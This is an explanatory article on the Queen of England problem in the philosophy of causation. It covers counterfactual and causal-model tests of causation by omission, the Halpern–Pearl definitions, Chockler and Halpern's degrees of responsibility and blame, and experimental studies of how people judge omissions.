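# The Queen of England Problem: Why Counterfactual Tests of Causation Find Too Many Causes

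## The gardener, the Queen and the dead flowers

The Queen of England problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of causation about outcomes that many people could have prevented. In the standard case, a gardener promises to water someone's flowers during a hot week but does not, and the flowers die. The gardener's failure clearly seems to have caused their death, and the obvious reason is that they would have lived if the gardener had watered them. But they would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them. By the same reasoning, her failure to water them was also a cause, as was that of everyone else alive at the time. The puzzle is to count the gardener's failure as a cause without counting the Queen's or, if that is impossible, to explain why.

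Absence causation is causation in which the cause or the effect is something that did not happen or was not there, such as a lack of rain. An omission is an absence that consists of someone not doing something. An outcome E depends counterfactually on C when E would not have occurred had C not occurred. The puzzle arises for anyone who treats this dependence as enough for causation and also allows omissions as causes. It concerns single episodes, such as the death of these flowers this week, rather than general claims, such as "drought kills flowers".

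### Counterfactuals and closest worlds

"Had the gardener watered the flowers, they would have lived" is a counterfactual conditional, a sentence about what would have happened if something had gone differently. Philosophers long distrusted such sentences because they refer to possibilities that never happened. Around 1970, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis used possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone, to give a rule for when these sentences are true. Lewis believed that other worlds are as real as this one, but most philosophers who use the rule do not.

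In Lewis's version, from *Causation* (1973), "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. (It is also trivially true if A is impossible.) The more a world resembles the actual world, all respects considered, the closer it is. In some worlds where the gardener waters the flowers, the heat, the soil and the plants are just as they actually were, and the flowers live. In others the flowers die anyway, perhaps because a dog digs them up an hour later. The dog is a further departure from what actually happened, so those worlds are further away, and it is true that if the gardener had watered the flowers, they would have lived.

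Adding detail to the "if" clause of a counterfactual can change whether it is true. Collins, Hall and Paul (2004), in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, compare this to finding the nearest town. The nearest town with a bank may have no hardware store, while the nearest town with both a bank and a restaurant has one. Similarly, the flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, but not if he had watered them with bleach.

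By the same rule, the flowers would have lived if the Queen had watered them. Among the worlds in which she waters them, the ones where they live are closer to the actual world than the ones where they die. She was unlikely to come, and all of these worlds are far from the actual one, but that makes no difference because the rule compares them only with one another.

Lewis also had to hold the past fixed, so he excluded backtracking conditionals, which are conditionals about how the past would have differed if a later event had been different. Suppose the gardener forgot all the week's chores, so the cat went hungry and the flowers died. If backtracking were allowed, one could reason that if the cat had eaten, that would have been because the gardener remembered the chores, and the flowers would have been watered too. The cat's hunger would then count as a cause of the flowers' death. For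 Lewis, the closest world where the cat eats matches the actual world until shortly before the feeding. Then something small changes, the gardener feeds the cat, and the flowers still die.

Lewis preferred a late departure because it preserves more of the actual course of events than an early one. It requires a small "miracle", a local breach of the actual laws of nature. If those laws are deterministic, the present could not be different unless the laws or the past were different too. Keeping the laws fixed would mean that even the slightest change in the present requires a change in the whole of history, which Lewis called absurd.

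Lewis later tried to explain why the closest world shares the actual past and not the actual future. Cracking an egg leaves many traces, such as a shell in the bin and the cook's memory. A world without the cracking but with the same later history would need a separate miracle for each trace, while a world with the same earlier history needs only one. Adam Elga objected in 2000 that making one tiny change to the cooked egg and its pan, then running the laws backwards, already gives a past in which nobody cracked the egg. Collins and colleagues find the objection serious but think a theorist of causation can accept it and simply stipulate that the past stays fixed. The theorist then takes the complete state of the world at the time in question, changes it locally, just enough to remove the event, and uses the laws to work out what happens next.

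### From dependence to causation

Lewis used these conditionals to define causal dependence. Where c and e are distinct events that both occurred, e depends causally on c if e would not have occurred without c. Two events are distinct if they are not identical, neither is part of the other, and neither implies the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of writing "Larry". Someone who had not written "rr" would not have written "Larry", but writing "rr" is part of writing the name, not a cause of it.

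Lewis took dependence between distinct events to imply causation, but he did not accept the converse. Suppose two assassins target a dictator. The first shoots him, and the second, who would otherwise have fired, sees her pull the trigger and holds back. The death does not depend on the first assassin's shot, yet her shot caused it. Lewis therefore defined c as a cause of e if a chain of events runs from c to e, each depending on the one before. The first assassin's shot counts as a cause because the death depends on the bullet's flight, which depends on the shot.

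A great deal of later work concerns cases like the assassins, where there is causation without dependence. In the Queen's case there is dependence without, it seems, causation, so adding chains of dependence does not rule her out as a cause. Her case threatens the principle that dependence is sufficient for causation, which counterfactual theorists have been least willing to give up. Hall (2004), in *Two Concepts of Causation*, calls this principle the cornerstone of every counterfactual analysis.

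In 1973 Lewis considered only events in the everyday sense, such as battles and kisses, and it is not obvious that an omission is an event. He addressed this question in the 1986 *Postscripts to "Causation"*, where he described an omission as the nonoccurrence of any event of a certain sort. Supposing that the omission did not happen means supposing that some event of that sort did. His example is Fred, who sleeps when he should be taking precautions.

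Lewis saw three ways of fitting Fred into the theory:

- There is an event of omitting the precautions, which would have occurred whether Fred slept, loafed or chatted. Lewis was uneasy about events that could occur in such dissimilar ways.
- There is no such event, and the theory needs a special conditional for omissions: what would have happened if some event of the kind "Fred takes precautions" had occurred?
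- Fred's omission simply was his nap. The theory then has to suppose the nap away only in so far as it was an omission, since a Fred who skipped the nap might have loafed instead.

He left the choice open in 1986, but he later let causal dependence hold between events or their absences, which makes the gardener's failure to water the flowers a cause of their death. For the flowers, all of these options lead to the same question of what would have happened if some event of the kind "the gardener waters the flowers" had occurred. "The Queen waters the flowers" also describes a kind of event, so the same question can be asked about her.

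### Variables, equations and interventions

Many philosophers now put the same ideas in terms of causal models, currently the most popular way of connecting causation with counterfactuals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A causal model consists of variables, which stand for things that could go one way or another, and equations, which show how the values of some variables determine the values of others.

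Suppose the gardener relies entirely on a phone alarm. Let A be 1 if the alarm rings and 0 if it does not, let G be 1 if the gardener waters the flowers and 0 if not, and let F be 1 if the flowers live and 0 if they die. The model has two equations:

G = A
F = G

In each equation, the variable on the right determines the one on the left, but not vice versa. The alarm did not ring in the actual week, so A = 0, and therefore G = 0 and F = 0.

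An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves everything that isn't downstream of it unchanged. Suppose a neighbour marches the gardener to the flower bed and stands there until the watering is finished. The modeller represents this by replacing the equation G = A with G = 1 and keeping the rest. F becomes 1, but A stays at 0 because the neighbour did nothing to the phone. So the flowers' survival depends on the watering, but the alarm doesn't depend on it. An intervention on F, say with a spray that keeps plants alive without water, changes neither G nor A. Lewis got the same results by excluding backtracking, and the procedure closely resembles the recipe of changing the state of the world at one time and running it forward.

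Omissions need no special treatment in this framework. The gardener's not watering is the value G = 0, just as watering is G = 1, so nobody has to decide whether it is an event. But the framework leaves the choice of variables to the modeller. This model has no variable for the Queen, and the definition of an intervention doesn't determine whether it should have one.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

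The puzzle can now take an exact form. Each of these claims is plausible taken alone:

(1) Omissions can be causes.

(2) Dependence between distinct things is enough for causation.

(3) Had the Queen watered the flowers, they would have lived.

(4) The Queen's not watering the flowers did not cause their death.

The contradiction takes a few lines.

- The Queen did not water the flowers, and they died.
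- To suppose her omission away is to suppose that she watered them. By (3), they would then have lived. So their death depends counterfactually on her omission.
- Her omission and the death are distinct. Neither is part of the other, and neither implies the other, since flowers often survive without royal help.
- By (1), omissions are among the things that can be causes, so (2) applies to hers.
- By (2), her omission caused the death.
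- By (4), it did not.

Someone might try to avoid the problem by accepting (1) for the gardener's omission but not for the Queen's. That amounts to rejecting (2). The death depends on her omission exactly as it depends on the gardener's, so anyone who counts only one as a cause must think that causation by omission requires more than dependence.

Weslake (2013) points out in *Proportionality, Contrast and Explanation* that if dependence is sufficient for causation and omissions can be causes, events have many more causes than common sense recognises. He adds the necessary qualifications to (2) that the dependence must be of the ordinary, non-backtracking kind, and that cause and effect must not be related logically or as part and whole.

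Philosophers have given up different claims. Helen Beebee rejects (1). In *Causing and Nothingness* (2004) she holds that causation is a relation between events and that omissions are not events, so neither the gardener's failure to water the flowers nor the Queen's caused anything. She still accepts that the flowers died because the gardener failed to water them, since on her view an explanation can give information about an event's causal history without naming one of its causes. But her view implies that the ordinary and apparently true statement that the gardener's failure caused the flowers' death is false. Beebee replies that her opponents' theories also conflict with common sense. People ordinarily deny that the Queen's failure caused the death, but it did cause the death according to any theory that counts every omission on which the death depends as a cause.

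Those who reject (2) hope to avoid both problems by finding a further condition that the gardener's omission meets and the Queen's does not. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré appealed to what is normal, and others have appealed to how seriously we should take the possibility that the Queen might have come. There are also reasons to doubt (2) that do not depend on the Queen. In a case from Carolina Sartorio that Weslake discusses, the Prince of Wales eats a biscuit instead of watering a plant as he promised. If he had not eaten the biscuit, he would have watered the plant, so the plant's death depends on his eating it. Sartorio denies that eating the biscuit killed the plant.

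Lewis rejected (4). He held that the Queen's omission is a cause, and that people leave it out because mentioning it would be pointless. Few people reject (3). A critic could say that the possibility of the Queen watering the flowers is too remote to consider, but that is usually a reason to ignore the conditional when looking for causes, not to call it false.

### Where the example comes from

The gardener example predates the Queen example. In *Causation in the Law*, a study of how courts and ordinary speakers identify causes first published in 1959, Hart and Honoré discussed a gardener who fails to water flowers. According to Beebee, they hold that people single out one omission over another because it is abnormal. She applies this view to Flora, who usually waters her neighbour's orchids and then stops. Flora's stopping is abnormal, while the failure of people on the other side of the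 world to water the orchids is not.

Peter Menzies turned the contrast into an objection to Lewis in 2004. His first example, which Baltimore (2011) quotes in *Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation*, involves no omissions. A smoker develops lung cancer, which he would not have developed had he not smoked, had he lacked lungs, or had he never been born. Menzies thought it absurd to call the man's lungs or his birth a cause of the cancer, and complained that Lewis could not separate causes from such background conditions. Omissions make the problem worse. Menzies's example is a gardener who does not water a plant in sweltering weather, though that is the gardener's job, and everyone else who does not water it either. Weslake reports that Menzies called the difficulty "the problem of profligate causes", while Baltimore gives the name as "the problem of profligate causation".

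The puzzle was named after the Queen in the same year, in a paper on another topic. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, describes a plant that she promised to water. She notes that the Queen's failure to water it would also seem to be a cause of its death, and calls this the "Queen of England problem". She presents it as a difficulty that others had already noted. Her version involves a promise instead of a professional gardener.

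Sartorio brought up the Queen to compare that problem with a worse one. Two workers at a chemical plant must each press a button at the same moment to prevent an explosion. In one variant, a machine operates the second button, and it jams, so pressing the first button would not have prevented the explosion. Sartorio argues that the first worker's failure to press is not a cause of the explosion here. If it were, we would also have to count omissions that would have mattered only if something else had also been different, and then almost any omission would cause almost anything. For example, her failure to carry an umbrella in Wisconsin would be a cause of the death of a friend's plant in Argentina, since someone might have been disposed to fly out and water the plant if she carried one.

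The Queen of England problem is narrower. Only failures to water the plant count as causes, and the death really did depend on each of them. They also count as joint causes, each contributing a very small part of what the death required, since Sartorio, the Queen and everybody else all had to fail to water the plant.

The name is still used, though it is not quite accurate. Weslake points out that there have been no monarchs of England since the Act of Union of 1707.

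### Blame, explanation and science

Causing the flowers' death would not by itself make the Queen blameworthy, since people cause many things that they could not have foreseen and that nobody holds against them. But counting her as a cause weakens a common ground for excusing people. Many philosophers hold that a person is responsible for an outcome only by causing it, through an act or an omission. Sartorio imagines that she and a sniper both fire at her enemy, and the autopsy shows that only the sniper's bullet reached him. She is then responsible for trying to kill him but not for his death, because she did not cause it. If every omission on which an outcome depends is a cause, this requirement excuses none of the people who could have watered the flowers, and only the promise separates the gardener from the rest. Sartorio herself argues that the requirement is false, using a version of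 the button case in which both workers choose not to press.

Explanation raises a similar question, even for someone who denies that absences cause anything. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* uses the example of a carton of milk that has gone off. Clover's failure to put it in the fridge explains why it went off, while the Queen's failure to do so does not, though either of them could have saved it. Beebee says that the flowers died because the gardener did not water them, so she too needs to explain why it would be odd to say that they died because the Queen did not water them. Her answer is that some absences are more salient than others.

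Scientists also cite absences as causes, as when doctors attribute scurvy to a lack of vitamin C, and they too leave out most of the absences on which a result depends. Beebee gives an example that involves no human omission. A geranium survives a London winter because there is no frost. It would also have died if a hungry koala had eaten it, yet nobody would list the koala's absence among the causes of its survival. Hart and Honoré's appeal to abnormality classifies both absences correctly, since a London winter without frost is unusual and one without koalas is not. But broken promises and neglected duties cannot explain the difference, because the example involves neither.

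## What a literal intervention test says about everyone

A causal model turns the argument that makes the Queen a cause into a short calculation. Number everyone alive from 1 to n. Let Wi be 1 if person i waters the flowers during the week and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if the flowers die and 0 if they live. Assume that one watering, by anyone, is enough to save them. The equation for D is then:

D = (1 − W1) × (1 − W2) × … × (1 − Wn)

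If every W is 0, the product is 1 and the flowers die. If even one W is 1, one of the factors is 0, so the product is 0 and they live. With three people there are eight possible weeks:

| W1 (gardener) | W2 (Queen) | W3 (neighbour) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

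The top row shows the actual week. Each of the three rows below changes one person's omission to a watering, and D falls from 1 to 0. The same happens with any number of people, because setting any Wi to 1 makes one factor of the product zero. If n is eight billion, the death therefore depends on each of eight billion omissions.

According to Hitchcock's *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007), Y depends on X in a model if replacing X's equation with X = x′, for some value x′ other than X's actual one, changes the value of Y. D therefore depends on each of the Ws, because setting any one of them to 1 changes the value of D.

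Adding the gardener's promise to the model does not help. The promise cannot appear in the equation for D, because a can of water helps the flowers equally whoever pours it. It can appear in the equation for W1, much as the phone alarm did, because it affects whether the gardener waters. But an intervention on W1 removes that equation, including the promise, and leaves the equation for D, in which W1 and W2 are interchangeable.

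### How unlikely the Queen was to come

The test does not refer to probability. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern leave the intervening action and its causes out of the model. The modeller can therefore set W2 to 1 without saying how the Queen heard about the flowers or why she cared. Giving her visit a probability of one in a billion would not change the result, because the flowers live if W2 is 1, and the test does not consider how likely that is.

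How the Queen got there matters more in Lewis's theory. In the closest world where the gardener waters the flowers, a small miracle in his brain moments earlier can make him remember. If the Queen was at Balmoral, her Scottish castle, a change that late would not get her to the flower bed in time. Either the world has to depart from actual history hours earlier, when she sends for a car, or the miracle has to be large enough to move her across the country at once. A royal visit would also change the rest of the afternoon, since the police would close roads and the neighbours would come out to look. So the worlds where she waters the flowers are further from the actual world than the worlds where the gardener does.

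Lewis's ordering of worlds therefore does reflect something like her remoteness, but this doesn't affect the verdict, because his rule compares the worlds where she comes only with one another. Halpern and Pearl point out in *Causes and Explanations* that an intervention can be read the same way, with the solution of the altered equations describing the closest world. Their procedure finds that world without measuring how far away it is.

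### Too few causes and too many

The dependence test also has the opposite fault. Suppose two assassins fire at the same moment and either bullet would have been enough. Let A and B be 1 if the respective assassin fires, and let E be 1 if the victim dies:

E = max(A, B)

Both assassins fire, so A, B and E are all 1. If we set A to 0, E is still max(0, 1) = 1, and setting B to 0 instead also leaves E at 1. The death depends on neither shot, so by this test neither assassin caused it.

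Philosophers call this symmetric overdetermination. It differs from preemption, as in Lewis's example of two assassins, where one fires and the other holds back but would otherwise have fired. Lewis's chains of dependence work for preemption, but they fail when both bullets arrive together, because the death does not depend on either bullet's flight. Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people have no clear judgments about them. Hitchcock, using examples with poisoners, reports that most people, though not all, count each poisoner as a cause. If most people are right, the test finds too few causes here and too many in the case of the flowers.

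The flowers' death required every one of the omissions, so it was not overdetermined. An outcome is overdetermined when several things were each enough to bring it about, and no single omission was enough to kill the flowers. If the gardener had watered them, they would have survived without the Queen's help.

The resemblance to overdetermination is in the flowers' survival, which did not happen. Let L be 1 if the flowers live. Then L = max(W1, …, Wn), which has the same form as the assassins' equation. Any one watering would have been enough, so if both the gardener and the neighbour had watered, the survival would have been overdetermined. In the sixth row of the table, which represents this case, changing either watering back to an omission leaves D at 0.

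The flowers' death has the same structure as an example from Halpern and Pearl, in which two arsonists drop lit matches in a forest that will burn down only if both matches are lit. The fire depends on each match, so both count as causes, which hardly anyone would dispute. The flowers' death depends on the Queen's omission in the same way. If it is right to count an arsonist as a cause and wrong to count the Queen, the form of the equations cannot explain the difference.

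### Active routes

Much of the work on causal models has gone into revising the test to handle preemption and overdetermination. The revised tests add causes that the simple test misses and keep all the ones it finds. This is because, as Beckers and Vennekens observe, the most prominent accounts all follow Lewis in treating dependence as sufficient but not necessary for causation.

One repair comes from Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to fire if the trainee loses his nerve. Let T be 1 if the trainee fires, S be 1 if the supervisor fires, and V be 1 if the victim dies:

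S = 1 − T
V = max(T, S)

The trainee fires, so T = 1, S = 0 and V = 1. If we set T to 0, S becomes 1 and the victim still dies, so V does not depend on T.

T affects V along two routes, one direct and one through S. To test whether a route is active, Hitchcock holds the intermediate variables on all the other routes at their actual values and checks whether the outcome depends on the starting variable. With S held at 0, setting T to 0 gives V = max(0, 0) = 0, so the victim would have lived if the trainee had not fired and the supervisor had still not fired. The direct route is therefore active. Hitchcock counts one event as a cause of another when an active route connects them in an appropriate model.

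There is only one route from W2 to D, so there is nothing on any other route to hold fixed. The check for an active route is therefore just a check for dependence, which the Queen's omission passes. Adding detail to the model does not change this. Let M be 1 if the soil is moist, with M = max(W1, …, Wn) and D = 1 − M. The only route from the Queen to the flowers now runs through the soil, and it is still active.

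Overdetermination needs a weaker condition, because holding B at its actual value of 1 leaves the victim dead whatever A is. Hitchcock suggests letting the modeller set variables off the route to values they did not actually have, provided this does not change the variables along the route. Setting B to 0 while A stays at 1 leaves E at 1, so the change is allowed, and E then depends on A. Both assassins now count as causes. The Queen counts too, because the weaker condition also allows the modeller to change nothing.

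Hitchcock's one way to exclude the Queen is to require that an appropriate model leave out possibilities we consider too remote. But this requirement determines which variables go into the model before any routes are examined. Once W2 is in the model, the route from it is active.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl generalise the idea of testing for dependence under changed circumstances, which they call contingencies. Their definition applies to combinations of variables as well as to single ones. For a single variable, X = x is a cause of an outcome when these conditions hold:

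- X actually has the value x, and the outcome actually occurs.
- For some other value x′ and some setting of a group of other variables (the contingency), two things are true. (a) With the contingency in place, changing X to x′ removes the outcome. (b) With X left at x, the outcome still occurs if all or only some of the variables in the contingency take their new values, and it occurs even if any of the variables outside the contingency are put back to their actual values.
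- The cause contains nothing superfluous. This prevents "dropping a match and sneezing" from counting as a cause of a fire.

Clause (b) is meant to exclude preempted causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Under the contingency that Billy does not throw, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw correctly passes clause (a). But if Suzy does not throw, the shattering depends on Billy's throw, so his passes clause (a) as well. We can add a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. Its actual value is 0, since the bottle had already shattered when his rock got there. If we reset it to 0 in the imagined case where only Billy throws, the bottle stays whole, so Billy's throw fails clause (b).

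*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later simplified the definition by letting a contingency hold variables only at the values they actually had. If "Billy's rock hits" is held at 0, its actual value, and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because no contingency of this kind makes the shattering depend on it.

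In the same paper, Halpern proves that if an outcome depends on X = x in the simple way, then X = x is a cause by the original, updated and modified definitions. The proof uses an empty contingency, in which no other variable changes. Clause (a) then requires only that changing X removes the outcome, which is true by assumption. Clause (b) requires that the outcome occur when X and any other variables have their actual values, which it does. The cause has no superfluous parts because it is a single variable. Substituting W2 = 0 for X = x and D = 1 for the outcome makes the Queen's omission a cause of the flowers' death under all three definitions.

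The modified definition makes the Queen's staying away a whole cause of the flowers' death, but makes each assassin's shot only part of a cause of the victim's death. If B is frozen at 1, the victim dies whatever A is, and the same holds with A and B swapped, so neither shot is a cause on its own. Only the two shots together are a cause, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause. He adds that the things ordinary speakers call causes often turn out to be parts of causes, so being only part of a cause does not clear the assassins. Still, it is strange that the Queen's staying away ranks higher than a shot that hit the victim.

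These repairs can also make the Queen a cause where simple dependence does not. Suppose that someone pours weedkiller on the flowers during the dry week, and that the drought and the weedkiller, each sufficient alone, kill them at the same moment. The flowers' death does not depend on the Queen's omission, because the weedkiller would have killed them even if she had watered them. But their death does depend on her omission under the contingency that nobody pours weedkiller, and clause (b) is satisfied because the flowers die whenever nobody waters them. The Queen is therefore a cause of their death by Halpern and Pearl's definition, and part of a cause by the modified definition.

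*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) refines the definition to take account of what is normal, and compares it with a similar test from tort law, the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under NESS, a condition is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it. Each assassin counts as a cause because one shot was enough by itself. The Queen also counts, because the heat and everyone's failure to water were together enough to kill the flowers, but would not have been without her failure.

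Halpern and Pearl discuss the same difficulty using a hospital example. Billy is ill on Monday, the doctor assigned to him forgets to give him his medicine, and he is still ill on Tuesday. The hospital has 100 doctors, and any of the other 99 could have treated him. In a model with one variable for the assigned doctor's treatment and one for Billy's condition, only the assigned doctor's omission can be a cause. If the modeller adds variables for the other doctors, Halpern and Pearl accept that their omissions are causes as well. They leave the other doctors in the background to focus on Billy's own doctor, a choice they consider quite reasonable.

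They also welcome the fact that causal claims are relative to a model, since people can then argue about which model better represents the situation. This accurately describes many disputes. An inspector investigating why nobody in the hospital noticed Billy would have good reason to include all 100 doctors. But their definition gives no rule for when a doctor belongs in the model. If 99 of them are left out because Billy was not their patient, then the assignment determines which doctors count as causes, which the definition was supposed to do.

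### Degrees of responsibility

A natural compromise is to count the Queen as a very minor cause. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility looks suited to this. If X = x is a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the outcome depends on X. If X = x is not a cause, its degree is 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people have to switch before any one vote decides the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six is already decisive and has a degree of 1. The measure gives these results for the cases above:

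| Case | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Each voter in an 11–0 win | 5 | 1/6 |
| Each winning voter in a 6–5 win | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the two assassins | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each omission, if one watering was enough | 0 | 1 |
| Each omission, if the flowers needed two waterings | 1 | 1/2 |

The Queen and the gardener both score 1, the highest possible score. Each assassin scores 1/2. In the weedkiller case, the poisoner and the Queen both score 1/2, because one other change is needed before the death depends on either of them.

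In the last row of the table, the flowers die unless at least two people water them, so D is 1 when W1 + … + Wn is less than 2. Setting W2 to 1 on its own brings the total to 1, and the flowers still die. If one other person's omission is also changed to a watering, the total is 2 and the flowers live. So k is 1 and the Queen's score is 1/2, as is everyone else's, including the gardener's. If the flowers needed m waterings, every omission would score 1/m. The gardener could score higher than the Queen if he were allowed to water twice and she were not, but the modeller would have to build in that difference when choosing each variable's possible values.

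The number of people does not appear in the formula either. Eight billion people each have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the same dead flowers, and the definition does not require the degrees to add up to 1. In the election, each extra vote for the winner lowers the responsibility of the winner's other voters because it makes their votes less necessary, but an extra omission does not make the other omissions less necessary.

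Chockler and Halpern use probability only in their separate notion of degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility of an action, given what the agent believes beforehand. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

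Degree of blame does separate the Queen from the gardener. Her omission has a degree of responsibility of 1 if nobody else waters the flowers and 0 if somebody does, so her degree of blame is the probability she gives to nobody else watering them. If she thinks about the flowers at all, she presumably assumes that someone looks after them, so the probability is low. A gardener who knows that the owner is away and relying on him should put it close to 1. But this difference comes from their beliefs, and the Queen's omission is still just as much a cause. The measure also gives some people the wrong degree of blame. A gardener who wrongly believes that the owner's sister is watering the flowers gets a low degree, unless, as Chockler and Halpern allow, one uses the beliefs he ought to have had. A neighbour who watches the flowers wilt, knowing that nobody else will water them, gets a degree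 of 1, although he never promised to water them.

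## Whether people really deny that the Queen is a cause

The only support so far for claim (4), that the Queen's not watering the flowers did not cause their death, is that it seems obvious. Philosophers who hold it usually add that it is common sense. Since 2007 some of them have tested this by giving people short stories and asking what caused what.

The answers could show that people rate an omission higher as a cause when it breaks a norm (a standard of what usually happens or ought to happen), or that they deny an omission is a cause unless it breaks a norm. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, point out that ratings can shift without any such denial. Suppose people rate how far they agree that an omission was a cause, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). If the gardener averages 7 and the Queen 5, people count both as causes and think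 the gardener is the better example. If the gardener averages 3 and the Queen 1, they count neither as a cause. The gap is two points in both cases, but neither result supports claim (4) in the way the puzzle needs. That would require people, on average, to agree that the gardener's omission was a cause and disagree that the Queen's was.

### Ropes and red lights

Livengood and Machery (2007), in *The Folk Probably Don't Think What You Think They Think*, doubted that ordinary people treat absences as causes at all, and told philosophers who assumed so that "you ought to go out and check". According to Henne (2013), in *Cause by Omission and Norms*, they had 95 University of Pittsburgh students read that Susan, a very good climber, had to climb a rope in gym class and climbed all the way to the rafters. On a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, 49 students rated the claim that the rope not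 breaking caused Susan to reach the rafters, and their average was 2.73. The other 46 rated the claim that she reached the rafters because the rope did not break, and their average was 3.50.

Susan's success did depend on the rope not breaking. Livengood and Machery then tried a version in which the rope was old and worn out and Susan was nervous about it, so that readers would consider that it might break. "Caused" still averaged only 3.06, not significantly higher than before, and "because" averaged 4.00.

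These ratings fit claim (4), because a rope is supposed to hold. But the students never rated an absence that broke a norm, so their ratings also fit the view that people refuse to call any absence a cause. If that view is right, people would reject both the gardener and the Queen as causes.

Later work makes such a general refusal unlikely. In *Much Ado About Nothing*, Khemlani, Bello and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment in which participants read that not having one fictitious medical condition causes a second, and that having the second causes a third. When asked what followed, if anything, 66% concluded that not having the first condition causes the third.

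Livengood and Machery suspected that their wording might matter too, because people might deny that an absence "caused" something and still accept it as a partial or contributing cause. Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues, in *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, therefore asked whether something was "one of the causes", the notion Lewis said he was analysing. In their first experiment, 587 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read about two drivers approaching an intersection. Greta has a green light, and Rachel has a red light but is not paying attention. Neither stops, and they collide.

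Each participant rated one statement, either about a driver's going into the intersection or about her not stopping. Ratings averaged 5.96 for statements about Rachel and 3.30 for statements about Greta, although the collision depended on both drivers. Ratings did not differ significantly between actions and omissions. Clarke and colleagues had also told a third of the participants that many things were causes of the collision. They had told another third the same thing and added that the collision would not have happened if, for example, Greta had not driven into the intersection. This added explanation is close to Lewis's theory, but it did not change participants' ratings.

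A second experiment, with 197 people, used a story in which neither driver brakes. Participants gave Rachel an average rating of 6.03 as a cause, and Greta 3.48. They rated Rachel's not braking (5.98) about as highly as a cause as they rated her turning left in another version of the story (6.08).

So Greta's average was on the "disagree" side, as claim (4) would lead one to expect, but about 38% of the participants in the first experiment agreed at least slightly that she was one of the causes. The disagreement was also easy to shift. In a third experiment, with 144 people, the traffic light malfunctions and shows green to both drivers. Rachel now drives through a green light, just as Greta did in the first story, yet agreement that her not stopping was a cause averaged 4.58, slightly above neutral. For the light's malfunction, the average was 6.13. In a fourth experiment, with 81 people,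 a physics student says that Rachel is legally to blame but that, considering the physics, Greta's driving into the intersection was also one of the causes. Agreement that Greta's driving was a cause, considering the physics, then averaged 4.62.

People who firmly believed that conduct within the rules cannot be a cause would not answer like this. But Greta is an imperfect stand-in for the Queen, because her car was in the crash. Some people who called her a cause may have been thinking of the car, and might not say the same of someone who was far away.

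### A yes-or-no question

Henne and colleagues complained that earlier experiments had shown only that norms shift ratings, so they designed their own to test whether people deny causal statements. Participants answered yes or no to a causal statement and then said how confident they were. The researchers combined the two answers into a scale from 1 (a very confident no) to 14 (a very confident yes), with a midpoint of 7.5.

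The first story was about an invented game called Bash Ball, in which Bashers stand still and throw balls at the other team's Runners. Zach, a Basher, does not tell his teammate Harmon, a Runner, where the other team's Basher is, and that Basher puts Harmon out of the game. In one version Bashers may talk to their Runners, so a good teammate would have warned Harmon. In the other the rules forbid it. Of the 29 people who read that Zach was allowed to speak, 21 (72%) said his silence caused Harmon to get out, compared with 7 of the 29 (24%) who read that he was not. The averages on the combined scale were 9.79 and 4.55, the first significantly above the midpoint and the second significantly below it.

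This is denial as well as a shift. But Zach's case differs from the Queen's because the rules prohibited him from speaking, while nothing prohibited her from watering the flowers. Readers may have felt that Zach had no real choice, which nobody would say of the Queen.

The second experiment comes closer to the flowers. A machine called the K4 MAGNUM breaks down because nobody has put oil in it. Oiling it is Janet's job. In one version Kate is the backup, and in the other nobody expects her to do anything about the oil. The 65 participants answered a question about each woman:

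| | Janet's omission caused the breakdown | Kate's omission caused the breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Kate is the backup (37 people) | 95% | 92% |
| Kate has no duty to oil it (28 people) | 96% | 21% |

Kate does the same thing in both versions, and in both the machine would have run if she had oiled it. The versions differ only in whether she had a duty to oil it, yet the majority's answer changes. Six of the 28 people who read that she had no duty called her omission a cause. If they had been guessing, so few would have said yes only about twice in a thousand tries. This result is the strongest support for claim (4) in these experiments.

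It also rules out the simple explanation that people say no to Kate because they have already said yes to Janet and think an event has only one cause. When Kate was the backup, nearly everybody named both women, and Janet's score hardly changed.

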